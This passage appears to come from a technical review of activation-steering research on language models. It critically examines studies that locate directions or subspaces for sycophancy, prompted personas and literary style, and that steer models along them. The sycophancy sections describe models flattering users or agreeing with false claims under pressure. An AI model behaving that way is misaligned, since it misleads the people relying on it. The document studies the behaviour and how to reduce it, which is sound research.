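The targeted behaviour changed far more than the others in every case, although the test could not detect some side effects. The unsteered model almost never agreed with a false claim, because the test items had been filtered by the model's knowledge. Steering against genuine agreement could therefore hardly have reduced sycophantic agreement, even if a single mechanism produced both. The praise measure is also narrow, because it only classifies the adjective the model produced when made to complete the phrase "you are".

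A harder test used TruthfulQA questions without the filter. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation 49.8% of the time. Subtracting the direction for sycophantic agreement lowered this by 4.5 points and changed genuine agreement by only 0.2 points. In five-turn conversations where the user keeps pressing a false assumption, adding the direction made the model give in about a quarter of a turn earlier. Steering remained selective in both settings, but its effects were much smaller.

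Vennemeyer and colleagues also projected out each behaviour's whole subspace and scored the edited activations along the original mean differences. They report AUROC, the probability that a random example with the behaviour scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Removing a behaviour's own subspace necessarily reduced its AUROC to near chance (0.44 to 0.55), because the scoring directions lie inside the removed subspace.

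In later layers, removing one behaviour's subspace left the other behaviours detectable, so the direction for sycophantic agreement doesn't lie within the subspace for genuine agreement, or the reverse. In early layers, removing the subspace for either kind of agreement made the other harder to detect, as expected if they share a general agreement signal there. Steering also stayed selective after the researchers removed the other two behaviours' subspaces. These experiments don't test whether projecting out sycophantic agreement would stop a model from agreeing with false claims.

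### Three hypothesised motives

People flatter and give way for different reasons. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) looked for similar distinctions in Gemma-2-9B. They proposed three modes of sycophancy, built from traits in the HEXACO model of human personality. The motive for agreeing is to keep a relationship warm in the passive affiliative mode, to win approval in strategic ingratiation, and to avoid disagreement that feels risky in the defensive conflict-avoidant mode. They present the modes as hypotheses and don't claim that the model has these motives.

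Their data are 948 situations involving social pressure. In one, a respected doctor praises a patient who has private doubts about her treatment. The model received each situation under four system prompts, one for each mode and a neutral one for a balanced, honest person. The situation accounts for nearly everything in the activations, since those of two personas facing the same situation had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Jain and colleagues therefore worked with deviation vectors, which they computed by subtracting the activation under the neutral prompt from the activation under a mode's prompt for the same situation.

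K-means then separated the activations of the four personas perfectly at layer 18. The replies were much harder to tell apart. A language model asked which of five personas (these four and an anti-sycophantic one) had written each reply was right 57.8% of the time. It recognised conflict avoidance in only 18.7% of cases, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing.

The modes also overlap, with cosine similarities of 0.63 to 0.87 between their average deviations. Jain and colleagues suggest that steering with a single sycophancy vector works because it pushes along the part the modes share. Some of this overlap may come from the prompts, since all three describe someone who gives way under social pressure and are longer than the neutral prompt.

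Deviation vectors remove the effect of the situation but keep everything the persona prompt adds. The activations come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and every activation for a mode follows the same paragraph of instructions. Activations from three prompts asking for different accents would probably separate just as cleanly.

Jain and colleagues checked this with 80 scenarios that contain no persona. In 20 of them a vulnerable person seeks reassurance, in 20 agreement could bring status or promotion, in 20 a hostile person threatens conflict, and 20 are neutral. A new probe at layer 18 identified the kind of pressure correctly in 58 of the 60 non-neutral scenarios (96.7%), so the result doesn't depend on the wording of a persona prompt. But Jain and colleagues warn that regularities in the text might explain the separation. The probe could be detecting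 vulnerability, a promotion or anger in the text rather than any mode of sycophancy.

A better test is to apply a probe trained on the personas to these scenarios. At layer 18 the probe was right 35.0% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. The persona prompts shift all activations by a constant amount. After the researchers corrected for this by standardising the two sets separately, accuracy rose to 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22. The matching directions in the two sets still had cosine similarities of only 0.08 to 0.12. Some of what the probe learned from the personas carries over to the scenarios, but most of the separation between modes in the main experiment seems to come from the prompts.

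### Sufficient without being necessary

To test sufficiency, Jain and colleagues found the principal directions of each mode's deviations at layer 18, projected the mode's average deviation onto them, and added the result to the model's activations while it ran with the neutral prompt. With eight directions, this recovered 0.98 of the behavioural shift for ingratiation, 0.86 for passive affiliation and 0.40 for conflict avoidance.

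Only the first of these figures is reliable. Its standard deviation was 0.34, compared with about 2.3 for the other two. For conflict avoidance, the recovered share fell from 1.53 with four directions to 0.40 with eight and 0.12 with sixteen. The experiment adds one vector, the average deviation, whatever the number of directions. Extra directions only reproduce that vector more completely, so the result does not mean that ingratiation has eight dimensions.

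For necessity, they projected 32 principal directions out of the activation at the last token of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions for the next token changed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. They then computed

necessity = (KL_ablate − KL_random) / (KL_full − KL_random)

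Here KL_ablate is the change from removing the mode's directions, KL_random the change from removing equally many random directions, and KL_full the change from setting the whole layer's output to zero. A score of 0 means that removing the mode's directions has no more effect than removing random ones, and 1 means that it has as much effect as zeroing the layer's output. At layer 22 the scores were 0.063 for passive affiliation, 0.008 for ingratiation and 0.012 for conflict avoidance. Choosing the directions by independent component analysis instead raised the ingratiation score to 0.068. At layer 18, where adding the directions had worked, all scores were below 0.003.

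Jain and colleagues attribute the contrast to redundancy. Suppose a signal has two copies, either of which is enough to produce flattery. Adding one copy to a neutral run then produces flattery, but deleting one from a sycophantic run doesn't stop it, because the other copy remains.

The second copy could be in the same activation or at another token. After the researchers removed the top ten directions at layer 18, a probe recognised the three modes 34% of the time on average, about what guessing among three would give. It still recognised the neutral persona every time, so the activation still separated sycophantic from neutral personas but held little linear trace of which mode was active. The other tokens are a more obvious source, because the edit changes only one token at one layer. The persona prompt stays in the text, and later layers can read it again through attention.

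The necessity scores may also be low because of their scale, since zeroing a layer does far more than remove a persona. *Gotta Catch them all* provides figures for a rough estimate. Near the end of the model, predictions under the passive affiliative persona differed from those under the neutral one by a KL divergence of only 0.11. Switching off ten attention heads produced a divergence of 0.07 for this persona, which Jain and colleagues give as 4.4% of the full layer's effect, so the full effect was about 1.6. On that scale, turning the persona completely into the neutral one would score about 0.07, close to the 0.063 they measured. These numbers come from different experiments, so they don't establish that the removal worked, but a low score is compatible with nearly complete removal. Dividing by the divergence between the sycophantic and neutral runs would give a more useful measure, preferably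 over whole replies, since the next token alone may reveal little about a persona.

### Scaling a hundred dimensions at once

If sycophancy has many components, a single steering vector may miss some of them. To address this, *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces PAS, a method designed to turn sycophancy up or down with one coefficient.

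They made 200 contrast pairs from MMLU questions. Both prompts in a pair ask the same question, state the user's opinion and end with "Answer: (A)", but they list the options in different orders. In one prompt, (A) is the wrong option that the user favours, and in the other it is the correct option, which the user has rejected. The two prompts therefore end with the same tokens, but only one of the answers is sycophantic.

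The researchers then applied centred PCA to the differences. They kept 100 directions at layer 25 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 150 at layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B. With P for the projector onto these directions and μ for the mean difference, PAS changes every token's activation at that layer to

h′ = μ + β²P(h − μ) + β(I − P)(h − μ)

At β = 1 the activation doesn't change. Suppose μ is zero and the activation is (2, 4), with the first entry lying in the subspace. With β = 1.5 the activation becomes (4.5, 6), and with β = 0.5 it becomes (0.5, 2). Both entries grow or shrink, but the one in the subspace changes proportionally more.

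Values above 1 generally made the models more honest, and values below 1 made them more sycophantic. The formula doesn't explain why, because a value above 1 amplifies the part of an activation inside the subspace whichever way that part points. Chen and colleagues don't claim to know the mechanism. They chose the layer where the share of an activation's squared length inside the subspace best distinguished honest prompts from sycophantic ones. In Qwen, that share averaged 54% for honest prompts and 46% for sycophantic ones, so raising it may make an activation more like those from honest prompts.

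Across three models and three datasets, PAS at its best setting of β raised honest answers by an average of 13.5 points and lowered sycophantic ones by 15.4. Steering with the mean difference changed them by 8.2 and 13.2 points, and putting example dialogues in the prompt by 11.7 and 13.4. PAS therefore improved on example dialogues, the best simple method, by only about two points on each measure, but its effect was much more predictable. The rank correlation between its coefficient and honesty averaged 0.92, compared with 0.46 for example dialogues and −0.12 for the mean difference, where stronger steering often moved behaviour the wrong way. The pattern also held for free-form answers, though each test there had only 30 examples.

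Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately:

| Version | Rank correlation with honesty |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.92 |
| Exponent 1.5 in place of 2 for the subspace | 0.32 |
| Exponent 2.5 in place of 2 for the subspace | 0.14 |
| A different layer | 0.18 |
| A different number of directions | 0.09 |
| Only the part in the subspace kept | −0.21 |
| Only the remainder kept | 0.18 |

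They conclude that every choice is essential, but the table also suggests that the method is fragile. Changing the exponent from 2 to 1.5 mainly weakens the extra scaling of the subspace. If honesty rose smoothly with that scaling, the weaker version should have produced smaller changes in much the same order, but it did not. Keeping only the subspace made some models stop giving either of the expected answers at β = 1.8. Projecting the subspace out and keeping only the remainder still lowered sycophantic answers by up to 13.4 points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more activity in the subspace makes a model honest. None of these tests included a random-subspace control.

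The 100 directions that PAS keeps are not an estimate of sycophancy's dimension. After centring, 200 pairs can span at most 199 dimensions, so PAS keeps at least half of the dimensions the data could span. Chen and colleagues examined which words the top directions promote and found words of reasoning and agreement mixed with fragments of computer code that had no clear connection with sycophancy.

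The effect on other abilities is harder to judge. Chen and colleagues included the MATH dataset to check that mathematical reasoning is preserved, but their problems came with a suggestion from the user, so a higher score can mean better mathematics or less deference. In one example about drawing three consecutive cards of the same suit, Gemma accepted the user's wrong option at β = 1 and chose the right one at β = 1.5, though its working included the false claim that 44/22,100 equals 12/5,525. Measuring the effect on mathematics would require problems without suggestions.

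### Facts, opinions and small directions

The number of directions needed to represent sycophancy may depend on the model. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared two ways a model gives in when a user pushes back. In factual sycophancy, the model withdraws a valid correction. In opinion sycophancy, it abandons a neutral position and adopts the user's view. For each of two models, they collected 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations of each type.

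| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the two steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| AUROC of the factual probe on facts / opinions | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.61 |
| AUROC of the opinion probe on opinions / facts | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.70 |
| Variance along the best separating direction | 0.1% | 84.7% |

In Gemma, one direction is nearly enough for both kinds of sycophancy. In Llama, the two steering vectors are close to perpendicular, and each works much better on the kind it was made for. Even so, a single Llama probe trained on both kinds reached 0.92 on each, so one score can be enough for monitoring even when the two kinds need separate edits.

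Baez and colleagues then tried to reduce both kinds of sycophancy in Llama without making the replies unclassifiable. One combined vector lowered the rate to 11% for facts and 14% for opinions, while two vectors with separate coefficients lowered it to 9% and 7%. Some of the extra reduction may come from the search, because two coefficients allow many more combinations and the researchers report the lowest rate for each kind.

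The last row of the table looks like a problem for any method that ranks directions by variance. In Gemma, the direction that best separates sycophantic from other replies accounts for a thousandth of the variance, while the largest remaining direction accounts for 46.6%. PCA on raw activations would therefore rank the sycophancy direction very low. PAS reduces this problem by applying PCA to paired differences, but its subspaces contain roughly half the squared length of an activation. If sycophancy is as small a component in other models as in this Gemma model, most of what PAS rescales is unrelated to sycophancy.

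The 0.1% is the share of variance along the one direction that Baez and colleagues found, not the share of the activation that sycophancy takes up. They used linear discriminant analysis, which maximises the separation between groups relative to the spread within each group. Like a trained probe, this method favours directions with little other variation. The direction it finds is therefore good for detecting sycophancy, but the mean difference could carry much more variance. The 84.7% in Llama may instead overstate sycophancy's share. Two directions together account for 97.7% of the variance there, and a few unusually large entries in the activations could cause that even if they had little to do with sycophancy.

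### Suppressing agreement with the truth

A vector meant to reduce sycophancy may simply make a model disagree more. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested this by presenting Llama-3-8B with both sides of 25 topics, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round". A model that agrees with both sides of a topic is following the user, whereas one that agrees with only one side may have a stable view.

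Buchan steered the model at layer 8 with the difference between its average activations before disagreeing and before agreeing. On seven topics where the model had tended to agree with both sides, steering reduced agreement, which had averaged 93.2%, by 88.9%. On well-established facts, agreement with the true statement started at 95.7% and fell by 14.3%. The model became less likely to agree that the Earth is round, for example. A test that used only false statements would not have shown this drop, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

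The steering direction projected equally onto sycophantic and factual agreement, so it wasn't specific to sycophancy. Buchan also found that the two kinds of agreement occupied different subspaces, with a similarity of about 0.15 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. But subject matter alone could produce that difference, because most of the sycophantic topics were matters of taste, such as tea against coffee, while the factual ones included vaccines and the moon landing. A random split mixes the topics, so it doesn't control for this.

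Equal projections can have unequal effects if the model gives some answers by a wider margin than others. Suppose it agrees whenever a score is above zero, and the score is 1 for "tea is better than coffee" and 5 for "the Earth is round". Subtracting 2 from both reverses the first answer and leaves the second unchanged. Agreement rates near 100% don't show these margins. Buchan found that steering reduced agreement more on topics where the model more readily agreed with both sides, with a correlation of 0.84 on 12 new topics. He acknowledges that this may measure how shallow the agreement is.

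The choice of layer may also matter. Layer 8 is a quarter of the way through Llama-3-8B, close to the relative depth at which the two kinds of agreement only begin to separate in Qwen3-30B. A direction estimated there would mostly capture agreement in general, which fits the equal projections. Later layers distinguish the two kinds better, but Buchan's steering had almost no effect at layer 24. To leave true agreement intact, an edit would have to act after the two kinds separate but before the answer is fixed.

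## Six prompted personas extracted by iterative nullspace projection

Models acquire tendencies to refuse and to flatter in training, so these appear without prompting. A prompt can also specify a trait, such as using emoji or sounding frustrated. Malik and ElSherief study how to strengthen or weaken a trait that the prompt specifies. They call this modulation, as distinct from injecting a trait that the prompt doesn't specify. Their method, PaSS, assigns each persona a subspace of about 20 to 35 directions.

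### Modulating a trait and injecting one

Suppose an activation's component along an emoji direction is 4 when the prompt asks for emoji and 0 when it doesn't. Adding 3 to both values gives 7 and 3, so the model may start using emoji even without the instruction. Doubling them gives 8 and 0, so it changes only the activation that already had the trait.

Adding a vector can produce a behaviour the prompt doesn't request or strengthen one it does, but not equally well. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on format instructions, such as answering in JSON or in lower case. With no instruction in the prompt, the models met the requirement about 10% of the time by accident, and about 30% of the time with the vector added. With the instruction present, they already complied 60–90% of the time,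 and the vector noticeably improved compliance in only two of the four.

The way they set the strength may explain part of this. They added just enough to raise the activation's projection to its average level in prompts that contain the instruction. A prompt that already contains the instruction therefore needs nothing added on average, at least at the point where the model starts its answer. The edit can introduce a trait, but not push it far beyond the level that the instruction produces.

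Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, modulate one direction per layer. On prompts that already asked for a very brief answer, they amplified the component along a brevity direction, which shortened the average answer across five models from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. Doubling the component at every layer had produced degenerate text in preliminary tests, so they tuned a separate strength for each layer. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) also compared adding vectors with multiplying, but its multipliers rescale entire activation vectors, not just the part that represents a trait.

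It is also possible to modulate a prompt's influence without touching the activations. In *Context Steering* (2024), He, Pandey and colleagues run the model with and without a piece of context, such as "I am a toddler", and compare the scores it gives each possible next token:

s′ = s_with + λ(s_with − s_without)

At λ = 0 the output doesn't change, and at λ = −1 the context has no influence. When asked to explain Newton's second law to the toddler, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave the formula F = ma at λ = −1 and talked about chasing toys at λ = 3. This method needs no training or subspace, but it does need a copy of the prompt without the context. Editing activations could be more useful when a trait has built up over a long conversation, because there may be no sentence to remove.

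### From two prompts to a subspace

Malik and ElSherief start with 350 of the 500 maths problems in MATH-500. They chose maths because neither the questions nor the answers normally show any of the personas. They give Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each problem twice, once after the sentence "You are an assistant" and once after a sentence describing the persona. The table shows what each persona sentence asks for and how many directions the method found at layer 20.

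| Persona | What the instruction asks for | Rank in Llama-3-8B | Rank in Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Using emoji | 22 | 27 |
| Capitalisation | Only upper-case letters | 22 | 35 |
| Indian culture | Responding as an Indian assistant would | 20 | 33 |
| Chinese | Responding only in Chinese | 23 | 36 |
| Refusal | Refusing to answer | 22 | 26 |
| Frustrated | Being a frustrated assistant | 18 | 28 |

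The method uses the two versions of each problem as contrast pairs, with a label for each version, although Malik and ElSherief describe it as working without supervised contrastive examples. It doesn't need examples of the persona's behaviour, because the activations come from the prompt, before the model has written anything.

A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the persona sentence has the same activations in front of every problem. The average over a prompt's tokens therefore contains a nearly constant trace of the instruction, somewhat weaker for longer problems, and a probe can separate the two sets by this trace alone. This makes the emoji probe's perfect accuracy weak evidence about how the model represents writing with emoji.

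Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), run until new probes fall to chance, then gives the persona subspace. With P as the projector onto it, every activation splits into two perpendicular parts,

h = Ph + (I − P)h

which Malik and ElSherief call the persona part and the content part. "Content" here means everything the probes didn't use.

These ranks aren't the personas' dimensions, because INLP can take many rounds to erase a label that removing one direction would erase. The table gives another reason to doubt that rank measures dimension. Writing in capitals has a higher rank than frustration in both models, although it is a mechanical habit and frustration can show in many ways. Qwen also has a higher rank than the other model for every persona, although its activations have fewer entries (3,584 against 4,096).

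Malik and ElSherief repeated the extraction with 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 350 problems and found that the number made little difference to the persona and content scores. This also suggests that the extraction mainly captures a shift common to all the pairs, since a handful of pairs is enough to estimate such a shift, while twenty finer directions should need many more.

They also applied PCA to each persona's average activations. The first direction separated refusal from frustration, the second Chinese from Indian culture, and the third emoji from capitals. They interpret these as axes of behaviour, identity and style. Six averages span at most five dimensions after centring, and the researchers chose two personas for each category in advance, so it is hard to tell how much of this arrangement would remain with sixty personas.

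### Removal and reversal

PaSS multiplies only the persona part by its coefficient, so a coefficient of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes that part, and −1 reverses it. The suppression results that Malik and ElSherief report use −1, so a large effect doesn't show that removing the subspace would remove the persona. The edit may be pushing the model towards some opposite of the persona.

The experiments may not have followed the formula. In a test of two wordings of the emoji instruction, 0 is labelled as the baseline, −1 as a decrease and 1 as an increase. Those labels would fit a coefficient that measures the amount added, as λ does in *Context Steering*. In that case, 0 would leave the model unedited, −1 would remove the persona part and 1 would double it.

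When Llama was instructed to use emoji, its emoji scores were 0.185 at −1, 0.395 at 0 and 0.539 at 1. If the formula is right, the unedited model scored 0.539, and deleting all 22 directions lowered this by about a quarter. If the labels are right, deletion lowered the score from 0.395 to 0.185, or by about half. Either way, deletion did not remove the persona. When the instruction said that the assistant "likes" emoji, the scores ranged from 0.214 to 0.443, so how strongly the edit controls emoji use also depends on the instruction's wording.

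### The comparison with single directions

The results only partly support the abstract's claim that PaSS modulates personas more strongly than methods that add a single direction vector. On Llama, PaSS clearly beats both the difference in means and the first principal component for emoji and Indian culture, but the difference in means suppresses refusal, capitalisation and Chinese more than PaSS does. The Qwen results cover only five of the six personas.

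On Llama, steering with the PCA baseline weakens the capitalisation, Chinese and frustration personas when it is meant to strengthen them. Simply choosing the sign that agrees with the mean difference would probably have removed this handicap.

Where PaSS performs better, the comparison can't show why, because the methods differ in two ways. PaSS uses around 20 directions instead of one, and it scales the activation's existing component along them instead of adding a fixed amount. Malik and ElSherief credit the scaling, which adapts to how much of the persona each activation contains. The brevity experiment shows that this advantage needs only one direction. Scaling only the component along the mean difference and comparing the result with PaSS would show whether the other directions help.

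They would also need a random control, and one matched only in rank might disturb the activations too little for a fair comparison. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares difference-in-means steering vectors with three stricter controls: vectors of the same length, vectors computed from the same examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. Over 109 combinations of settings, the real vectors moved behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while all three controls stayed near zero. The third control would suit PaSS best, because reversing or doubling a large part of an activation may change the answers regardless of what that part represents.

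When Malik and ElSherief replaced the logistic probe with a small neural network, the range of control on Llama was similar for most personas, but amplification of Chinese was about 50% stronger. With either probe, refusal, frustration and capitalisation responded less than emoji and Chinese.

### Other datasets and other instructions

Malik and ElSherief tested whether subspaces fitted to maths prompts transfer to other tasks by applying the subspaces from MATH-500 to three other datasets. They measured the persona cost, which is how much of the range of control is lost on the new task, and the content change, which is how much the quality of the answers shifts.

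PaSS kept the content change small throughout. Its persona cost was close to the best method's for Chinese on GSM8K and for refusal on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, but substantially higher for emoji on TinyAlpaca, a set of general instructions. PCA had a steadier persona cost but damaged the answers more, and the difference in means kept more of its range than PaSS for both emoji and Chinese. PaSS transferred worst in the emoji test. Of the two tests without harmful requests, this one is further from the original data, because GSM8K also consists of maths problems.

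The content score can't be independent of the refusal persona. On AdvBench the judge scores how well a response fulfils the request, so an edit that turns a refusal into an answer should raise that score, and a small change would be a sign of a weak edit. The same holds on maths problems, because a refusal contains no solution to mark.

Another experiment tested whether the edit could change compliance with one instruction without affecting the others. It used the 66 prompts in IFEval that forbid commas, each of which combines a task with several checkable rules. The comma subspace came from MATH-500 and one fixed sentence, and the edit was at layer 15 of Llama. At a coefficient of −2, compliance with the comma rule fell by 44%, while amplification raised it by 10%. Compliance with the other rules changed by at most 8%, and the score for the task itself by at most 20%.

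The comma result is the study's best evidence for selective control, because a program can check for commas. It also partly addresses the concern that the subspace depends on the wording of the persona sentence. The subspace came from a single phrasing, but it worked on IFEval prompts that phrase the rule in many ways ("refrain from", "avoid", "without"). The result is weaker evidence that content is preserved, because the task score varied by up to 20%, twice the gain from amplification.

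Malik and ElSherief also amplified an instruction to be unbiased and tested it on 800 questions from BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes in which the right answer to an ambiguous question is that there isn't enough information. Llama chose that answer more often as the coefficient rose. Since that answer is wrong for unambiguous questions, the benefit depends on whether Llama stays accurate on them.

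### Adding the emoji directions one at a time

INLP produces its directions in order, so Malik and ElSherief could edit with the first one, then with the first two, and so on, a procedure they call peeling. They tested it for emoji on 100 TinyAlpaca prompts. Llama averaged 9.50 emoji per response with only the first direction and 13.52 with all 22. The first figure is 70% of the second, but the first direction contributes less than that because the prompt already asks for emoji. New kinds of emoji appeared mostly at the start (6.6 per response with the first direction), and later directions mainly added more emoji of the same kinds.

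They see a nested structure in the responses, each building on the one before, and conclude that a persona is a composite of unevenly distributed sub-behaviours. Part of the nesting comes from the procedure, because a subspace made of the first five directions always contains the subspace made of the first four, whatever label the probes learn. The repetition of emoji doesn't come from the procedure, but it looks more like one habit growing stronger than several habits combined. For refusal, the number of directions needed to change the response varied with the topic of the request.

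A comparison with the mean difference fits the simpler account of emoji. The first probe's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.763 with it, and the later directions are much closer to perpendicular. The share of the mean difference's squared length that lies inside the subspace grows slowly:

| Number of directions | Share of the mean difference inside the subspace | Share of the second principal direction inside it |
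|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 3% |
| 2 | 62% | 3% |
| 5 | 72% | 4% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% |
| 22 | 90% | 21% |

Deleting probe directions removes the mean difference inefficiently. After 22 rounds, a tenth of it is still outside the subspace, whereas deleting the mean difference itself would have removed all of it with one direction. Some of the later rounds may do little more than remove what the first one missed.

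The last column shows that the subspace also captures a growing share of another large pattern in the activations. If that pattern represents the type of problem or the length of the prompt, editing along the later directions changes something other than the persona.

### Whether the content survives

Malik and ElSherief tested whether the two parts are independent by training new probes to find the persona in the content part. On fresh examples from Llama, linear probes scored 0.49 to 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Nonlinear probes did much better. One based on radial basis functions scored 0.73 to 0.79, and a small neural network scored 0.63 to 0.77. The content part also kept 12% to 25% of the length of the mean difference, with the most left for emoji. Scoring examples along this remaining difference ranked a random pair correctly 55% to 61% of the time.

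The researchers claim only linear separation, and the independence test supports that, though least cleanly for emoji. The test uses probes to check the content part for traces of the persona. But an edit rescales the persona part, so whether it preserves content depends on how much content that part contains, which the probes can't detect.

For emoji, Malik and ElSherief tracked probe accuracy as they added directions, and concluded that once emoji use has stabilised, further directions begin to erase content. In an appendix, they interpret the same decline in accuracy more favourably, as a sign that the content part is becoming independent of the persona. If the later directions do erase content, an edit meant to spare everything else would do better to stop after a few rounds than to run INLP until probes reach chance. Stopping early would give up some of the increase from 9.50 to 13.52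 emoji.

The answer scores are the direct evidence that content was preserved, but they have several weaknesses. Both models had to stop after 150 tokens. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) let a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B write up to 4,096 tokens on MATH problems, and it used 578 on average. Many of the PaSS answers must therefore break off before reaching a result. The judge compares the final value with the reference and also considers whether the reasoning is on the right lines, so an unfinished solution can earn credit only for its opening steps. An edit that made the model make mistakes later in a solution would not change the score.

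The scores are also low, between about 0.20 and 0.30 at every coefficient in the emoji tests on Llama. That alone isn't a sign of damage, since Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3 8B* gives the model's normal accuracy on MATH as 30.0%, but it leaves little room to see a decline. If every answer were scored as either right or wrong, a score of 0.27 on 150 problems would be uncertain by about 0.07 either way, a quarter of the score. Using the same problems and several runs narrows this, but a test where the model normally does well, such as GSM8K (79.6% on Azure's page), would be more sensitive.

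Programs count the emoji and capitals, and GPT-4.1-mini scores the other personas and the content. Two people checked the model's scores on 120 responses, covering refusal, Indian culture, frustration and Chinese. Their scores correlated at 0.95 with each other and about 0.79 with the model's. Agreement was lowest for frustration. For Indian culture, one of the two personas where PaSS clearly wins on Llama, the model's scores differed from the human ones by 0.20 on average. The study also reports that all the scores agreed to within 1 point, but any scores would, because the scale runs from 0 to 1. The check covered only persona scores, so nobody has compared the content scores with human judgement.

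Malik and ElSherief acknowledge that they tested only two models, of seven and eight billion parameters, and only short, explicit personas. The second limit weakens the case for modulation, because someone who can write "You are an assistant that uses emoji" can also delete the sentence, or ask for more emoji, without access to the activations. Modulation would be most valuable for traits that develop gradually over a long conversation, and they leave those to later work.

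## Writing style

Shakespeare's style combines vocabulary, grammar, rhythm and imagery, so it is harder to specify than the use of emoji or capital letters, which a short instruction can request and a program can count. That makes literary style a plausible case for a subspace of several directions. *Dressing Up LLM* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds such a subspace with a method called DRESS and compares DRESS with methods that steer along a single vector.

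### A style subspace in each attention head

Every layer of a model has many attention heads that work in parallel. Each head gathers information from earlier tokens, and the layer adds the heads' combined output to the residual stream. DRESS edits the output of selected heads in four steps.

1. Collect pairs of answers that differ in style but, ideally, not in meaning. Ma and colleagues took exchanges from Shakespeare's plays and had GPT-4 put the replies into modern English. They also took ordinary chatbot questions and had GPT-4 rewrite the answers in Shakespeare's manner, since people seldom talk to chatbots the way characters talk in plays. This gave about 4,000 pairs. A second dataset of similar size does the same for *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an 18th-century Chinese novel.
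2. Run Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on each question and answer, record every head's output at the last token, and train one probe per head to tell styled answers from plain ones. DRESS edits the 64 heads with the most accurate probes.
3. For each of those heads, stack the differences between styled and plain outputs, apply SVD, and keep the top 16 directions.
4. As the model writes, add a multiple αᵢ of each direction vᵢ to the head's output:

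αᵢ = λ(1 + γᵢ)βᵢ

Here βᵢ is the projection of the mean difference onto vᵢ, so a direction gets a larger push when the style shifts further along it on average. The adaptive term γᵢ changes at every token. It is the cosine between vᵢ and the vector from the current output to the average styled output, so the push should grow when the text is not yet in the target style. The overall strength λ was 3.

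The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, but it affects the strength of the edit. Suppose the mean difference is 2 along v, and γ is 0.5 because the current output falls short of the styled average. With λ = 1, the push towards the style is 1.5 × 2 = 3. If SVD had returned −v instead, β would be −2 and γ would be −0.5, reducing the push to 1. Ma and colleagues' procedure doesn't orient the directions, so the adaptive term may weaken the edit along some of them when it should strengthen it. Flipping each direction to agree with the mean difference would fix this.

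### Comparison with single vectors

Ma and colleagues scored the answers to 400 new questions per dataset on three measures. Style is the share of answers that a separately trained classifier assigns to the target style. Meaning is the cosine similarity between embeddings (vectors that summarise a text) of the edited and unedited answers. Fluency is 1/(1 + log perplexity), where perplexity is lower when the unedited model assigns the text a higher probability. The overall score is the product of the three. The table shows all four scores for *Dream of the Red Chamber*, in percent, and only the overall score for Shakespeare.

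| Method | Style | Meaning | Fluency | Overall | Overall, Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, in 6 layers | 77.5 | 63.6 | 31.4 | 15.5 | 23.9 |
| First principal direction, in 11 layers | 58.5 | 67.7 | 42.2 | 16.7 | 21.1 |
| ITI, one vector in each of 64 heads | 84.7 | 70.3 | 36.7 | 21.8 | 25.5 |
| DRESS without the adaptive term | 89.0 | 70.9 | 37.8 | 23.8 | 26.9 |
| DRESS | 97.0 | 70.8 | 42.4 | 29.1 | 28.9 |

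DRESS also beat a prompt with three examples (22.7 and 25.9 overall) and fine-tuning (23.5 and 24.5). On Llama-3-8B it again beat ITI, by 25.1 to 21.2 on the Chinese novel and by 32.7 to 31.4 on Shakespeare. About 40 pairs were enough for it to beat prompting on the novel.

The fourth row of the table shows DRESS without the adaptive term. The strengths are then fixed, so the 16 pushes in a head always add up to the same vector, which is the part of the mean difference that lies in the subspace. This amounts to single-vector steering with some noise filtered out, and it scores about as well as the best rival methods. Only the adaptive term lets the 16 directions act separately, and it accounts for most of DRESS's lead.

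That is some evidence that style needs more than one direction, but the adaptive term both lets the directions vary independently and adjusts the strength at every token. Ma and colleagues didn't test a single direction with an adaptive strength, so the gain might come from the adjustment alone. The comparison between PaSS and single directions had the same gap.

### Whether style is orthogonal to meaning

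DRESS assumes that style occupies a subspace orthogonal to meaning, so that edits within it don't change the content. Ma and colleagues argue that this holds because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. But a model learns its directions for style and meaning in training, so they needn't behave like random ones. For instance, archaic words tend to occur with archaic subjects, so the directions for the two may not be perpendicular.

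The argument is also weaker inside a single head, whose output has only 128 dimensions in these models. A 16-dimensional subspace contains, on average, an eighth of a random direction's squared length, or about 35% of its length. The style subspace would therefore overlap noticeably with the directions for meaning even if those directions were random.

The direct evidence comes from one randomly chosen attention head. Styled and plain answers had clearly different distributions along the top two directions of its style subspace, and nearly identical ones along two directions outside it. This shows that the subspace contains information about style, but not that it contains none about meaning. To show that, Ma and colleagues would have to test whether a probe can predict an answer's topic from the style subspace.

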